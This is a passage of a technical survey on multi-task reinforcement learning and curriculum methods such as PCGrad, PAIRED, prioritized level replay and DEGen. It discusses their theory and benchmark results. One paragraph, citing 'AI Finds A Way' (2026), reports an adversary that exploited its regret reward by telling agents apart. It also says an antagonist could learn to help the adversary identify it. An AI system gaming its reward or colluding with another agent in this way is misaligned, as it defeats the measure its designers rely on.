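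Ghosh and colleagues mainly blame noisy gradients, but their account of the stairs task sounds more like interference. The single policy learned long strides that worked on low steps but made the robot trip on high ones, which they attribute to a much stronger reward signal from the low steps. They did not measure gradient cosines, and separate policies would help with either problem. Some of the gain also came from merging the policies, since performance without merging was significantly worse on three of the five tasks, perhaps because the separate policies got stuck in poor solutions.

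Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, report a similar failure in a simulated penalty shootout. When they heavily randomized the starting positions of the ball and the players, the kicker did not learn to kick. With no randomization, it learned to kick, but only for one ball position. They solved both problems by starting with a little randomization and gradually increasing it.

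Their explanation is that wide randomization leaves too much to explore early on, which is a problem of missing signal. But the experiment cannot rule out interference, because a narrow range of positions makes the tasks more alike as well as making early success more likely. Gradual widening should therefore help whichever problem is the cause.

### Removing the conflict from the gradient

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) proposes a more direct remedy called PCGrad, short for projecting conflicting gradients. It computes a separate gradient for each task. Whenever two of them have a negative cosine, it removes from each the part that points against the other:

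$$g_1 \leftarrow g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\, g_2$$

and likewise for $g_2$, using the original $g_1$. It then adds up the results. Gradients that do not conflict stay as they are.

In the two-task example, projection changes the stronger task's speed from +0.10 to about +0.094 and the weaker task's from −0.006 to about +0.012, so the weaker task now improves and the stronger one slows only slightly. Projection can therefore stop one task from undoing another, but the weaker task's speed is still proportional to $u_2^2$. At a success rate of 1% it would be only about 0.00015, because projection cannot supply a signal where the agent almost never succeeds.

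*Gradient Surgery* reports substantially faster learning with its method, PCGrad, but later work questions both the explanation and the size of the benefit. With more than two tasks, PCGrad's result depends on the order of its projections. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that PCGrad works well only if this order is random, which would be odd if removing conflicts were what mattered. The original convergence proof covers only two tasks. *Recon* (2023) counted conflicts during training and found that such methods reduced their frequency only slightly, and in some cases increased it.

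The broadest challenge comes from *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022), which compared PCGrad and several rivals with the simplest approach, adding up the losses of all tasks and following the gradient of the sum. Its reinforcement learning tests used Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as pushing and grasping objects. The researchers gave every method the same standard improvements, including a larger store of past experience, a penalty on large policy weights and better scaling of rewards.

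With these in place, no specialized method did significantly better than the plain sum on either 10 or 50 tasks. PCGrad's average on 50 tasks was slightly higher, but a run took more than a week, compared with about 15 hours for the plain sum. Kurin and colleagues suspect that earlier comparisons favored PCGrad because the plain sum lacked proper reward scaling.

Kurin and colleagues also prove that PCGrad amounts to changing the weight of each task's loss at every step, and that these weights are partly random when there are more than two tasks. They think it helps mainly by reducing overfitting, as other sources of randomness do. Their results are a good reason to try the plain sum of the losses first. But the study compares final performance and the resources used in training, so it does not show that the gradients never conflict, and better reward scaling may itself weaken a conflict.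 They also acknowledge that the plain sum may do worse in settings they did not test.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

In *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks*, Joshi, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured the cosines directly while training agents with PPO. They found conflicts between tasks in the value network's gradients but no similar conflicts in the policy's. An algorithm without a value network raised success on the 50 Meta-World tasks from 63% to 74%. This fits their view that value prediction is the bottleneck, although removing the value network also removes any other errors it makes.

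They conclude that resolving gradient conflicts consistently improves performance, but their results for PCGrad do not support this. PCGrad scored 60% on the 50 tasks, below the 63% of plain PPO, though the confidence intervals overlap. FAMO, which adjusts task weights without computing separate gradients, reached 75%.

Their other test bed is closer to a randomized environment. A four-legged robot crosses 20 kinds of terrain, each at ten levels of difficulty, and its score is the share of waypoints it reaches. Plain PPO scored 54.5% and PCGrad 56.0%. A curriculum that started the robot on the easiest version of each terrain and moved it up a level once it reached 80% of the waypoints scored 68.1%. Adding PCGrad to the curriculum gave 68.4%.

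Giving each kind of terrain its own output layer should reduce interference in the policy, but without the curriculum it lowered the score to 49.7%. A lack of learning signal therefore seems to have been a much bigger problem on these terrains than conflicting policy gradients. The comparison is indirect, because the curriculum also changes which gradients the agent combines at any one time.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, studied 112 robot-arm tasks. They trained one small network, shared across tasks, to correct the actions of an existing policy, and used a separate value network for each task.

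Sharing one correction policy across tasks does not appear to have lowered success rates. A network trained on two tasks reached 93.5% on them, and networks trained on all 112 reached 93.6% to 94.7%. On 18 tasks left out of the correction training, the two-task network succeeded in 1% of episodes, compared with at least 50% for the 112-task networks. However, these networks only adjust a policy that already succeeds 19% of the time on the training tasks. An agent that learns from scratch has much less signal early on, which is when the ray interference model predicts the worst interference.

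### Interference between levels of one environment

Apparently nobody has published a measurement of interference between individual levels of a single randomized environment, such as pairs of mazes. The closest measurement is in *An Empirical Study on Hyperparameters and their Interdependence for RL Generalization*, by Song, Du and Jackson (2019). They trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels, and compared the gradients on the training and test levels. Where the cosine between the two gradients fell steadily, the agent did worse on the test levels. Each gradient is an average over many levels, so this comparison cannot detect conflicts between levels in the same set.

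Schaul and colleagues suggest some simple checks for interference. Researchers can track success on each task separately, to see whether progress on one task stalls while another improves, then resumes. They should look at individual runs, because averaging many runs hides plateaus. If the plateaus disappear when each task has its own network, trained on the same fixed data, interference probably caused them.

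An experiment with mazes could separate interference from missing signal. Researchers would first use a path search to set aside the mazes with no route to the goal. From the rest, they would choose hard mazes that a partly trained agent solves about 5% of the time and easier ones that it solves about half the time. They would then train copies of the agent on the hard mazes alone, on the hard mazes plus unsolvable ones, and on the hard mazes plus the easier ones. Every update would contain the same number of hard episodes with the same total weight.

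If the agent makes no progress even when trained only on the hard mazes, it lacks a learning signal. If it learns the hard mazes both alone and with unsolvable mazes in the mix, but stalls when easier mazes are added instead, the cause is either interference or added noise. Collecting more easy episodes per update, without increasing their total weight, would reduce the noise but not the interference.

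A more direct test would be to update the policy on only the easier mazes and measure whether success on the hard ones falls. Detecting a drop from 5% to 4% would take roughly 10,000 episodes before the update and 10,000 after it, which is feasible in a fast maze simulator.

*POPE* (2026) describes a small experiment of this kind in which a language model learned one hard problem, either alone or together with one easy problem. The model learned the hard problem much more slowly with an unrelated easy problem than alone, and slightly faster with a closely related one. The paper attributes the slowdown to ray interference. Two mazes usually have more in common than two unrelated reasoning problems, so interference between them may well be weaker.

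## How does regret tell hard tasks from impossible ones, and how does PAIRED use it?

A student's failures do not reveal whether a level is impossible or only too hard for now. Regret, the gap between the best achievable return on a level and the policy's own, does separate the two, at least in principle:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta) = \max_{\pi'} U(\pi',\theta) - U(\pi,\theta)$$

Regret is zero in a maze with a sealed goal, because both terms are zero, and in a maze the student has mastered, because the two terms are equal. It is high only where the student does badly and some other policy would do well.

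### Three ways to choose a policy

Suppose a level space contains 98 easy levels, one hard level and one impossible level. The best achievable return is 1 on each easy level, 0.95 on the hard one because it takes longer, and 0 on the impossible one. Policy X is perfect on the easy levels but fails on the hard one. Policy Y is a little slow on the easy levels but solves the hard one optimally.

| | Easy levels | Hard level | Impossible level | Average return | Worst return | Largest regret |
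|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Policy Y | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.05 |

Domain randomization maximizes the average return, which favors X. The maximin rule, proposed by the statistician Abraham Wald, compares policies by their worst return, and here they all tie because every policy scores zero on the impossible level. Minimax regret, which goes back to Leonard Savage, selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which is Y.

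A teacher that follows the maximin rule looks for the level with the lowest return, so it can always do well by building an impossible level, which teaches the student nothing. A teacher that looks for the highest regret gives policy X the hard level, because it gains nothing from the impossible one.

It is debatable whether Y is the better policy. It gives up 4.9 points in total on the easy levels to gain 0.95 on the hard one, because minimax regret doesn't weight levels by how often they occur. That is a poor trade if the agent will face easy levels 98% of the time. But designers usually choose a uniform training distribution because they don't know how often the agent will face each level, and then the training frequencies are a poor guide to what it will face.

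### When minimax regret guarantees success

Dennis and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that minimax regret picks a policy that solves every solvable level, if three conditions hold:

- Every achievable return is either a success, between $S_{\min}$ and $S_{\max}$, or a failure, between $F_{\min}$ and $F_{\max}$, and every success is higher than every failure.
- Returns within each band differ by less than the gap between the bands, so $S_{\max} - S_{\min}$ and $F_{\max} - F_{\min}$ are both smaller than $S_{\min} - F_{\max}$.
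- Some single policy succeeds on every level where success is possible.

To prove this, let $C = S_{\min} - F_{\max}$ be the gap. The policy from the third condition and the best possible policy both succeed on a solvable level and both fail on an unsolvable one. In either case their returns differ by less than $C$, so this policy's maximum regret is below $C$. Any policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret of at least $C$ there, so it cannot minimize maximum regret.

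The other two rules lack this guarantee. In one of the paper's counterexamples, a policy scores 100 on one level and −1 on another, where success is impossible. A second policy scores 0 on both. The maximin rule picks the second policy, although it never succeeds. The other counterexample has five levels, and a score of 75 or more is a success. One policy scores 75 on all five. Five other policies each score 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one, and each fails on a different level. For any distribution over the levels, the expected scores of these five policies average 80, so at least one of them has a higher expected score than the policy that always succeeds.

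The second condition does not hold for the maze reward that Dennis and colleagues use. An agent that reaches the goal after $T$ of $T_{\max}$ steps earns $1 - 0.9\,T/T_{\max}$, so successes range from 0.1 to almost 1, while the slowest success earns only 0.1 more than a failure. Minimax regret can then pick a policy that fails. Suppose a cautious policy searches every maze thoroughly and earns 0.3 in an easy maze where the best return is 0.95, for a regret of 0.65. A hasty policy earns the full 0.95 there but fails in a winding maze where the best return is 0.4, for a regret of 0.4. If these are the largest regrets of the two policies, minimax regret picks the hasty one, even if the cautious one solves every maze. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the guarantee may still hold in practice, but the theorem does not ensure it.

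The third condition can fail when the agent cannot see everything it needs. In the earlier example of the two identical doors, no policy succeeds on both layouts, so some regret remains however long the agent trains.

### How PAIRED works

In most environments nobody knows the best achievable return, so a teacher has to estimate regret. Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), the method that Dennis and colleagues introduced, does this with a second agent. They call the student the protagonist, the second agent the antagonist and the teacher the adversary. All three are neural networks, and in the maze experiments training proceeds as follows:

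1. The adversary starts with an empty 13 by 13 grid. It chooses one of the 169 cells for the agent, then one for the goal, and then places 50 walls one at a time. Choosing an occupied cell for a wall has no effect, so a maze can have fewer than 50. The adversary sees the whole grid, along with some random numbers that let it vary its designs.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the finished maze several times.
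3. The program estimates the regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. This estimate becomes the adversary's reward for the whole series of placements.
5. PPO updates all three networks, and the adversary builds new mazes.

The adversary gets no reward for a sealed maze, because both agents fail in it. It gets almost none for a maze that both agents solve equally well. Its reward is highest for mazes that the antagonist solves and the protagonist does not.

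In the published algorithm, the two agents also train on the estimated regret, the antagonist to raise it and the protagonist to lower it. Dennis and colleagues found that agents learned to solve more complex mazes when trained on the ordinary reward instead, probably because each agent's regret depends on luck in the other's runs. *JaxUED* (2024), a software library for environment design, trains both agents on the ordinary reward and only the adversary on the regret.

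Because faster solutions earn more reward, the adversary favors the easiest maze that the protagonist fails. Suppose the protagonist fails in two mazes, and the antagonist solves one in 10 steps and the other in 100. With a limit of 250 steps, the antagonist earns 0.96 in the short maze and 0.64 in the long one, so the short maze gives higher regret. Once the protagonist learns the short maze, its regret falls to about zero and the long maze gives higher regret. Difficulty should therefore rise as the protagonist improves. If every success earned the same reward, the adversary would have no reason to start with the short maze.

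### What the equilibrium theorem assumes

Theorem 2 in the same paper describes where this process could end. It assumes that the three networks are at a Nash equilibrium, where none can do better by changing alone, and that the adversary and the antagonist could not do better by changing together. These two then act as a single player whose gain is exactly the protagonist's loss. By the minimax theorem for such two-player games, the protagonist's policy is a minimax regret policy.

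Without the assumption about joint changes, a Nash equilibrium can leave the protagonist with high regret. Suppose the protagonist and antagonist both play simple mazes perfectly and always fail in labyrinths, and the adversary builds only simple mazes. The adversary gains nothing by building a labyrinth, since both agents would fail in it, and the antagonist gains nothing by learning to solve labyrinths, since it never meets one. This is a Nash equilibrium, even though the protagonist has high regret in every labyrinth. To escape it, the adversary would have to build labyrinths and the antagonist would have to learn to solve them as a joint change.

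Without that assumption, the paper proves only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, because the protagonist could always copy the antagonist and bring the regret to zero. This result is of little use unless the antagonist is good.

Neither theorem shows that training reaches an equilibrium. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) states this limitation for its own methods, which rest on the same theory. Gradient training of several networks against one another can cycle instead of converging.

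### The tests of 2020

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with domain randomization and with a minimax adversary, which has no antagonist and whose reward is the negative of the protagonist's return. They trained five copies of the agent with each method and tested each copy ten times in every hand-designed maze. In the maze called Labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for the minimax adversary and 0% for domain randomization. In the one called Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials, compared with 0% for both other methods. All three methods did well on mazes that differed from the training mazes only in the number of walls, though the minimax agents were clearly weaker with 50 walls.

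The PAIRED adversary's mazes also became harder during training. They started with few walls and short paths, and by the end the agents were solving mazes with shortest paths of about 15 steps. Agents trained with the minimax adversary solved mazes with paths about as short as those solved by agents trained on random mazes.

In a second experiment, the agent controlled a hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, while the adversary applied extra torques to its joints. The experimenters raised the adversary's strength from 10% to 100% of the robot's own over 300 rounds of training. At full strength, the minimax adversary made the task impossible, and the robot's return stayed near zero for the rest of training. The PAIRED adversary kept the task feasible because its reward depended on an antagonist that could still hop. When the experimenters later changed the robot's mass and the friction of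 the ground, the robot trained with PAIRED performed better.

These results support using regret instead of worst-case return, most clearly in the hopper experiment. They are weaker evidence that PAIRED is a good way to train agents. Ten trials of one trained agent are not independent, so a 40% success rate could mean that two of the five agents always solved Labyrinth and the other three never did. The researchers also chose each method's settings by testing agents on a different labyrinth and a different maze, so the final test is a weaker check of how well the methods handle unfamiliar mazes.

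Later work did not reproduce the 0% for domain randomization. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) trained agents on random mazes for about 4 billion steps, and these agents solved the Labyrinth test maze 51% of the time. Across the paper's eight test mazes, agents trained with PAIRED did about as well as those trained on random mazes. Jiang and colleagues had already shown by 2021 that agents trained on a replayed selection of random mazes outperformed the 2020 PAIRED agents after less than a tenth of the training steps.

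### A weak antagonist hides hard levels

In PAIRED, a level that neither agent can solve yet has an estimated regret of zero, just like an impossible one.

Mead and colleagues show how much this matters by adding a key and a locked door to the maze. In most random mazes the agent can ignore the key and treat the door as a wall. In a few, the door blocks the only route to the goal, and the agent has to fetch the key first. The antagonist trains on the same mazes as the protagonist, so if it has rarely needed the key, it fails in these mazes too. The adversary is then not rewarded for building them, and neither agent learns to use the key, as in the labyrinth equilibrium from the previous example. On test mazes that required the key, agents trained with PAIRED did extremely poorly.

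*Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021), which covers agents that operate websites, also warns that the adversary can't train the protagonist any further if the antagonist stops improving or gets stuck.

Dennis and colleagues had foreseen that a fixed antagonist might get stuck and tried two alternatives. One used a population of agents and compared the best with the average. The other used two agents and treated whichever was doing better as the antagonist. Both beat domain randomization and the minimax adversary on the hardest test mazes, but neither did as well as the original. Dennis and colleagues suggest that the adversary and the antagonist can't coordinate when the antagonist keeps changing.

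### Levels that merely suit the antagonist

An antagonist can also outperform the protagonist on a level that is not a useful challenge. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes an example in CarRacing. Early in training, the adversary found tracks on which the protagonist did much worse than the antagonist, and the protagonist never recovered. The adversary could then earn a high reward from very simple tracks. The tracks became much simpler after about 2 million steps, and after 5 million the protagonist still could not drive around a plain round one. The antagonist, which used the same learning algorithm on the same tracks, drove them easily.

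This outcome follows from the argument that regret favors the easiest task the protagonist fails. An easy track helps the protagonist only if the protagonist can learn from it. If it can't, the adversary has no incentive to build anything else, and the curriculum stops at that track.

An adversary that acts while the agents are playing can exploit the regret estimate more directly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an adversary that appeared to tell the two agents apart, applying stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist. The gap between their returns grew, but it no longer measured regret because the agents faced different tasks. The antagonist could learn to help the adversary identify it by returning to states that the adversary can recognize.

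The 2020 hopper experiment avoided this problem because its adversary saw only the time step and applied the same torques to both agents. In the maze, the adversary finishes the level before either agent moves, so it cannot favor one of them in this way, though it can still build mazes that suit the antagonist's policy.

### Little feedback for the adversary

The adversary is also a reinforcement learner, with a difficult task. It places 52 objects and then receives a single reward, which doesn't show which walls mattered. Some walls may be in parts of the maze that neither agent entered. The agents also keep changing, so a design that earned a high reward earlier may earn nothing now.

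The adversary can also lack a learning signal, as a student does on impossible levels. Dennis and colleagues tried a different way of building mazes, in which the adversary went through all 169 cells in order and placed the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing in each. Agents trained this way solved paths of only about 2 steps, instead of about 15. The researchers suspect that such an adversary, before training, builds mostly impossible mazes. Every estimate of regret is then zero, so the adversary learns as little as the agents do.

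Jiang and colleagues point out that an adversary that learns only by gradient updates is bound to adapt slowly. In their experiments, PAIRED eventually built mazes as complex as those a replay method found among randomly generated mazes, but it needed many times more updates.

Mediratta and colleagues found another problem, which they call entropy collapse. The adversary's choices became less and less random during training, until it was building a narrow range of mazes with fewer and fewer walls. Agents trained on these mazes did poorly in the test mazes.

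### Noise in the regret estimate

Each agent plays a level only a few times, so luck affects the estimate. The combination of the antagonist's best run and the protagonist's average also adds a bias. Take two identical agents that each solve a level with probability 0.5, earning 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let each play it four times. The antagonist's best return is 1 unless all four of its runs fail, so the expected estimate is

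$$1 - 0.5^4 - 0.5 = 0.4375$$

or about 0.44, although neither agent is better than the other. Because each agent has only four runs, the estimate for a single level also varies, with a standard deviation of about 0.35. A level that the antagonist always solves and the protagonist solves 60% of the time has an expected estimate of 0.40. The adversary thus earns slightly more from a level on which the agents are equal than from one on which the protagonist has something to learn from the antagonist.

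For identical agents with success rate $p$ and $n$ antagonist runs, the bias is

$$1 - (1-p)^n - p$$

The estimated regret is zero when the agents always fail or always succeed. With $n = 2$ it equals $p(1-p)$, the learnability of the level. With $n = 4$ it peaks at 0.47 when the agents succeed 37% of the time.

This bias can be helpful. If a perfect policy would always solve the level, an agent that solves it half the time has a true regret of 0.5, and 0.44 is a much better estimate than zero. The best run shows that the level is solvable, even if the antagonist solves it only occasionally. Dennis and colleagues chose the estimate for this reason, and found that it rewarded the adversary more accurately for building difficult but solvable mazes. But if a coin toss decides the outcome, the estimate is still 0.44 even though the true regret is zero.

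An experiment by Mediratta and colleagues suggests that the estimate does limit PAIRED's performance. They replaced the learned adversary with random edits to stored levels, but still scored the levels by the gap between the two agents. ACCEL, which edits levels in a similar way but scores them using the student's value network, did much better on three validation mazes and also did better in BipedalWalker. The gap between the agents therefore seems to be a poor score even when no adversary has to learn from it.

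### Keeping the two agents together

Mediratta and colleagues tested two fixes for PAIRED that keep its structure. One gives the adversary and both agents an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping their choices random. This should prevent the adversary from settling on a few designs.

The other is behavior cloning, in which one agent learns to imitate another. At regular intervals, the protagonist's training objective includes a penalty for differences between its action probabilities and the antagonist's. This suits the failure in CarRacing, where the protagonist could not drive tracks that the antagonist already could. In the two-way version, the antagonist also imitates the protagonist. The table gives the average return on 20 copies of Formula 1 tracks and the average success rate in 12 test mazes for agents trained on mazes with 25 walls or with 0 to 60 walls. The last row gives the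 replay method that the researchers compared against in each case.

| Training method | Race tracks | Mazes, 25 walls | Mazes, 0 to 60 walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 26 | 24% | 21% |
| With one-way cloning | 129 | 18% | 49% |
| With two-way cloning | 220 | 18% | 11% |
| With entropy bonus | 498 | 45% | 52% |
| With bonus and one-way cloning | 386 | 59% | 47% |
| With bonus and two-way cloning | 641 | 39% | 45% |
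| Replay method | 531 | 64% | 61% |

The entropy bonus accounts for most of the improvement. With the bonus, two-way cloning helps on the race tracks and one-way cloning helps in the 25-wall mazes, but the other version lowers the score in each case. Neither version helps in the mazes with 0 to 60 walls, though the differences there are within the noise. Mediratta and colleagues suggest that the two agents were already equally good in the sparse mazes, so the antagonist had little to gain by copying the protagonist. Cloning also makes the agents more alike, which reduces the gap between them that the adversary needs in order to find hard levels.

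The table probably overstates how much the repairs help. The researchers tried many settings for the bonus and the cloning penalty, while ordinary PAIRED kept its settings from earlier work, which included no bonus. They chose among the settings using three race tracks and three mazes that also appear in the final tests. But the rise from 26 to 498 on the race tracks is too large to attribute to how the settings were chosen. Much of PAIRED's poor reputation seems to come from running it without an entropy bonus.

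Jiang and colleagues proposed another repair, REPAIRED, which stores the adversary's best levels and trains the agents on those.

### Building the maze while the student explores it

Mead and colleagues address the lack of feedback with a method called Dynamic Environment Generation (DEGen). The student sees only a 5 by 5 patch of the maze, so the rest does not have to exist yet. Before each of the student's steps, a generator network fills in any cells that have just come into view, either leaving a cell empty or placing a wall, the goal, the key or the door there.

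Suppose a level's score is the average of some quantity $G_t$ over the student's steps. A generator that designs the whole maze in advance receives this average once, at the end of the episode. In DEGen, the generator receives a reward after each of the student's steps, so the reward comes soon after the cells that caused it. The generator also places only walls that the student sees, which removes one source of noise.

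DEGen has no antagonist. It estimates regret from the student's own value network with a measure that Mead and colleagues call maximized negative advantage (MNA). Suppose for a moment that the value function $V$ is exact and the level contains no randomness. The present policy earns $V(s_0)$ on average from the start. A better policy could repeat the first $k$ steps of a recorded run and then continue as the present policy does, which would earn the rewards collected so far plus the discounted value of the situation reached. The best such stopping point gives a lower bound on the regret:

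$$\text{Regret} \geq \max_{k}\left(\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i r_i + \gamma^k V(s_k)\right) - V(s_0)$$

In practice, the value network makes mistakes, so MNA uses shorter stretches of the run. For each stretch, it takes the highest value of the bracketed expression and subtracts the value at the end. Suppose the network predicts 0.5 at one point, 0.8 at a junction two steps later and 0.1 in the dead end that follows. Ignoring discounting, the estimate for this stretch is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. A high score marks a place where the student's predicted value was high and then fell. MNA averages these estimates over stretches of different lengths and over the whole run.

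A sealed maze can produce the same pattern if the value network overestimates returns. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any level the student has never solved. This removes impossible levels, but also solvable ones the student hasn't solved yet. The student's own success proves that a level is solvable, as the antagonist's success does in PAIRED, and both methods can miss a level that requires an entirely new skill.

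The next table gives the average success rates in eight hand-designed test mazes, over eight training runs. The test mazes require the key in all but the first row. For comparison, Mead and colleagues used MNA to score levels in two replay methods. Prioritized level replay (PLR) stores high-scoring random levels and trains on them again. ACCEL does the same but also edits the stored levels.

| Training mazes | Domain randomization | PLR | ACCEL | DEGen |
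|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 by 13, no key | 76% | 92% | 91% | 96% |
| 13 by 13, with key | 52% | 84% | 90% | 93% |
| 17 by 17, with key | not reported | 77% | 57% | 78% |
| 21 by 21, with key | not reported | 43% | 31% | 80% |

DEGen is clearly better than the best replay method only in the 21 by 21 mazes. In smaller mazes, it is at most slightly better. Mead and colleagues explain that random generation produces fewer useful mazes as the grid grows, because the door blocks the way less often. A replay method can select only from these randomly generated mazes, while a trained generator can learn to put the door where it blocks the way.

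DEGen needs both early feedback and the MNA estimate of regret. A generator rewarded with the same MNA score, but which designed the whole maze in advance, led to a success rate of only 34% in ordinary mazes and 8% in those with a key, both well below domain randomization. Placing the agent at random, as DEGen does, did not solve the problem. When DEGen used older regret estimates instead of MNA, it did no better than random mazes. Part of the benefit may come from variety rather than feedback, because the student's random moves also make the mazes more diverse.

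MNA does worse than an older score in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes to storage spots. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, because one unreachable box makes a level unsolvable. ACCEL solved 51% of the test puzzles with the older score but only 21% with MNA, while DEGen solved 49%. Mead and colleagues suggest that favoring hard levels, as MNA does, is less useful when most of the solvable levels are already hard.

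DEGen also took longer to run, at about 26 hours compared with about 7 for PLR and 6 for ACCEL. The table compares the methods after equal numbers of student updates, so it does not show how well the replay methods would perform if given as much time as DEGen. DEGen also requires the designer to know which simulator parameters affect what the agent sees next, which is simple in a grid but much harder for a robot with a camera.

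### A teacher that watches the student's test scores

Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, drop regret and give the teacher more information. Their method, SHED, has two layers. In the lower layer, a student trains on a level as usual. In the upper layer, each round of student training is a single step for the teacher, which observes the student's scores on 10 to 15 fixed evaluation levels and chooses the parameters of the next training level.

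The teacher's reward is the student's total improvement on the evaluation levels, minus a penalty when the improvement is uneven. An impossible level normally brings no improvement, so the teacher gets no reward for it. The method has no antagonist that could fall behind or collude, and the teacher gets feedback after every level. However, each teacher step requires a whole round of student training. To reduce the amount of student training needed, Li and colleagues train a diffusion model, a type of generative model, to predict how the student's scores will change after a given level, and they train the teacher on these predictions as well.

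In the SHED experiments, each student trained on only 50 levels before a new student replaced it. SHED's students scored higher on unseen random levels than those trained with PAIRED, ACCEL or domain randomization in a moon-landing task, BipedalWalker and mazes. PAIRED's results varied widely between runs.

The short training puts the other methods at a disadvantage. Each student received 1,000 PPO updates, whereas the original ACCEL experiments used 30,000. SHED's teacher also needs about 2,500 levels of practice before it is ready, so it is worthwhile only if it then trains many students. SHED measures progress on evaluation levels drawn from the same parameter ranges as the test levels, which gives it information that PAIRED doesn't receive.

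Li and colleagues acknowledge that their teacher may lose efficiency when it has many parameters to choose. BipedalWalker has eight. For the mazes, the teacher chose general features such as size and structure instead of placing walls, and ChatGPT drew a feasible maze to match. This avoids the problem of many choices that PAIRED's adversary faces with its 52 placements, and relies on a language model to ensure that the goal is reachable.

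## How does prioritized level replay choose what to train on?

A teacher can influence what the student learns by letting a random generator produce levels and choosing which ones the student plays again. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2021) turned this idea into a method known as PLR. The simulator only has to generate a level from an identifier, such as a random seed, and reproduce that level from the same identifier. PLR does not need to know which parameters the seed controls.

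PLR stores only each level's seed, so each replay is a new episode that the current policy plays on an old level. Some other algorithms instead store old episodes and learn from the recordings.

### The replay rule

For every level the agent has seen, PLR keeps a score and a note of when the agent last played it. Each episode then goes as follows:

1. PLR decides at random whether the agent plays a new level or replays an old one. In the main experiments, which use a fixed set of training levels, the probability of a replay equals the share of the set that the agent has already seen. New levels are therefore common at first and stop once the agent has seen them all.
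2. PLR draws the level, either uniformly from the unseen ones or from the replay distribution given below.
3. The agent plays one episode and trains on it.
4. PLR computes a new score for the level from this episode.

The score is the average absolute value of the advantage estimates over the episode. It is low on levels the agent has mastered or cannot solve, where returns match the value network's predictions, and tends to be highest on levels the agent solves only some of the time. Researchers disagree about how closely such scores track regret.

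PLR then ranks the levels, with rank 1 for the highest score, and replays level $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = (1-\kappa)\,\frac{(1/\text{rank}_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j (1/\text{rank}_j)^{1/\beta}} + \kappa\,\frac{c-C_i}{\sum_j (c-C_j)}$$

Here $c$ is the number of episodes played so far and $C_i$ is the value of $c$ when the agent last played level $i$. The first fraction favors levels with high scores, and the temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly. The second favors stale levels, meaning those the agent has not played for a long time. The weight $\kappa$ balances the two.

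With four levels and $\beta = 1$, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which add up to about 2.08. Ignoring staleness, the agent replays the levels about 48%, 24%, 16% and 12% of the time. A lower temperature raises the weights to a higher power and makes the distribution much sharper:

| Rank | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.3$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 24% | 9% | 0.1% |
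| 3 | 16% | 2% | under 0.01% |
| 4 | 12% | 1% | under 0.01% |

Staleness matters because a level's score reflects the policy that last played it. A level that was too hard a million steps ago may be the right difficulty now, but PLR cannot update its score until the agent plays it again. Suppose the agent last played the four levels 2, 10, 28 and 60 episodes ago, in order of rank, and $\kappa = 0.1$. With $\beta = 1$, the replay probabilities become 43%, 23%, 17% and 17%. With $\beta = 0.1$, they are about 90%, 1%, 3% and 6%, so the lowest-scoring level is more likely to be replayed than the one ranked second.

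Jiang and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0.1$ for their main results. At these settings, PLR mostly replays the highest-scoring level until the agent's returns there become predictable, and uses about a tenth of its replays to recheck the others. Always choosing the highest-scoring level did worse, and PLR improved on uniform sampling only when it used both scores and staleness.

### The Procgen results

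The main test used the 16 Procgen games. For each game, the agent trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps, and the researchers measured its return on 100 unseen levels from the same generator. They repeated this ten times per game and expressed the results as a percentage of PPO's return with uniform sampling of the training levels.

PLR averaged 128% of the score achieved with uniform sampling, and the previous leading method, UCB-DrAC, averaged 130%. UCB-DrAC alters the images the agent sees during training but not the choice of levels, so it was easy to combine with PLR. Together they reached 176%, a record for the benchmark at the time. On the harder version of the games, PLR improved on uniform sampling by 35% alone and by 83% when combined with UCB-DrAC.

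These averages depend heavily on a few games. The combination raised the return from 1.7 to 10.3 in Dodgeball and from 3.7 to 14.3 in BigFish. These two games account for about two thirds of the 76% gain, and the average gain on the other 14 is about 30%. PLR alone made a statistically significant difference in 10 of the 16 games. In Maze, the average return was 5.5 with or without PLR.

An earlier teacher, which scored levels by how fast the agent's returns on them were changing, averaged only 103% and did clearly worse than uniform sampling in the game StarPilot. Several other scores, including some based on the policy's uncertainty about its actions, improved results in some games and worsened them in others.

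Jiang and colleagues also used Minigrid tasks whose levels are graded by difficulty. PLR had no access to the grades, yet the levels it replayed became harder as training went on. On the hardest task, this shift began after about 4,000 policy updates. PLR, with 6,000 training levels, then outperformed uniform sampling from the full set of roughly 4 billion.

### A game with two teachers

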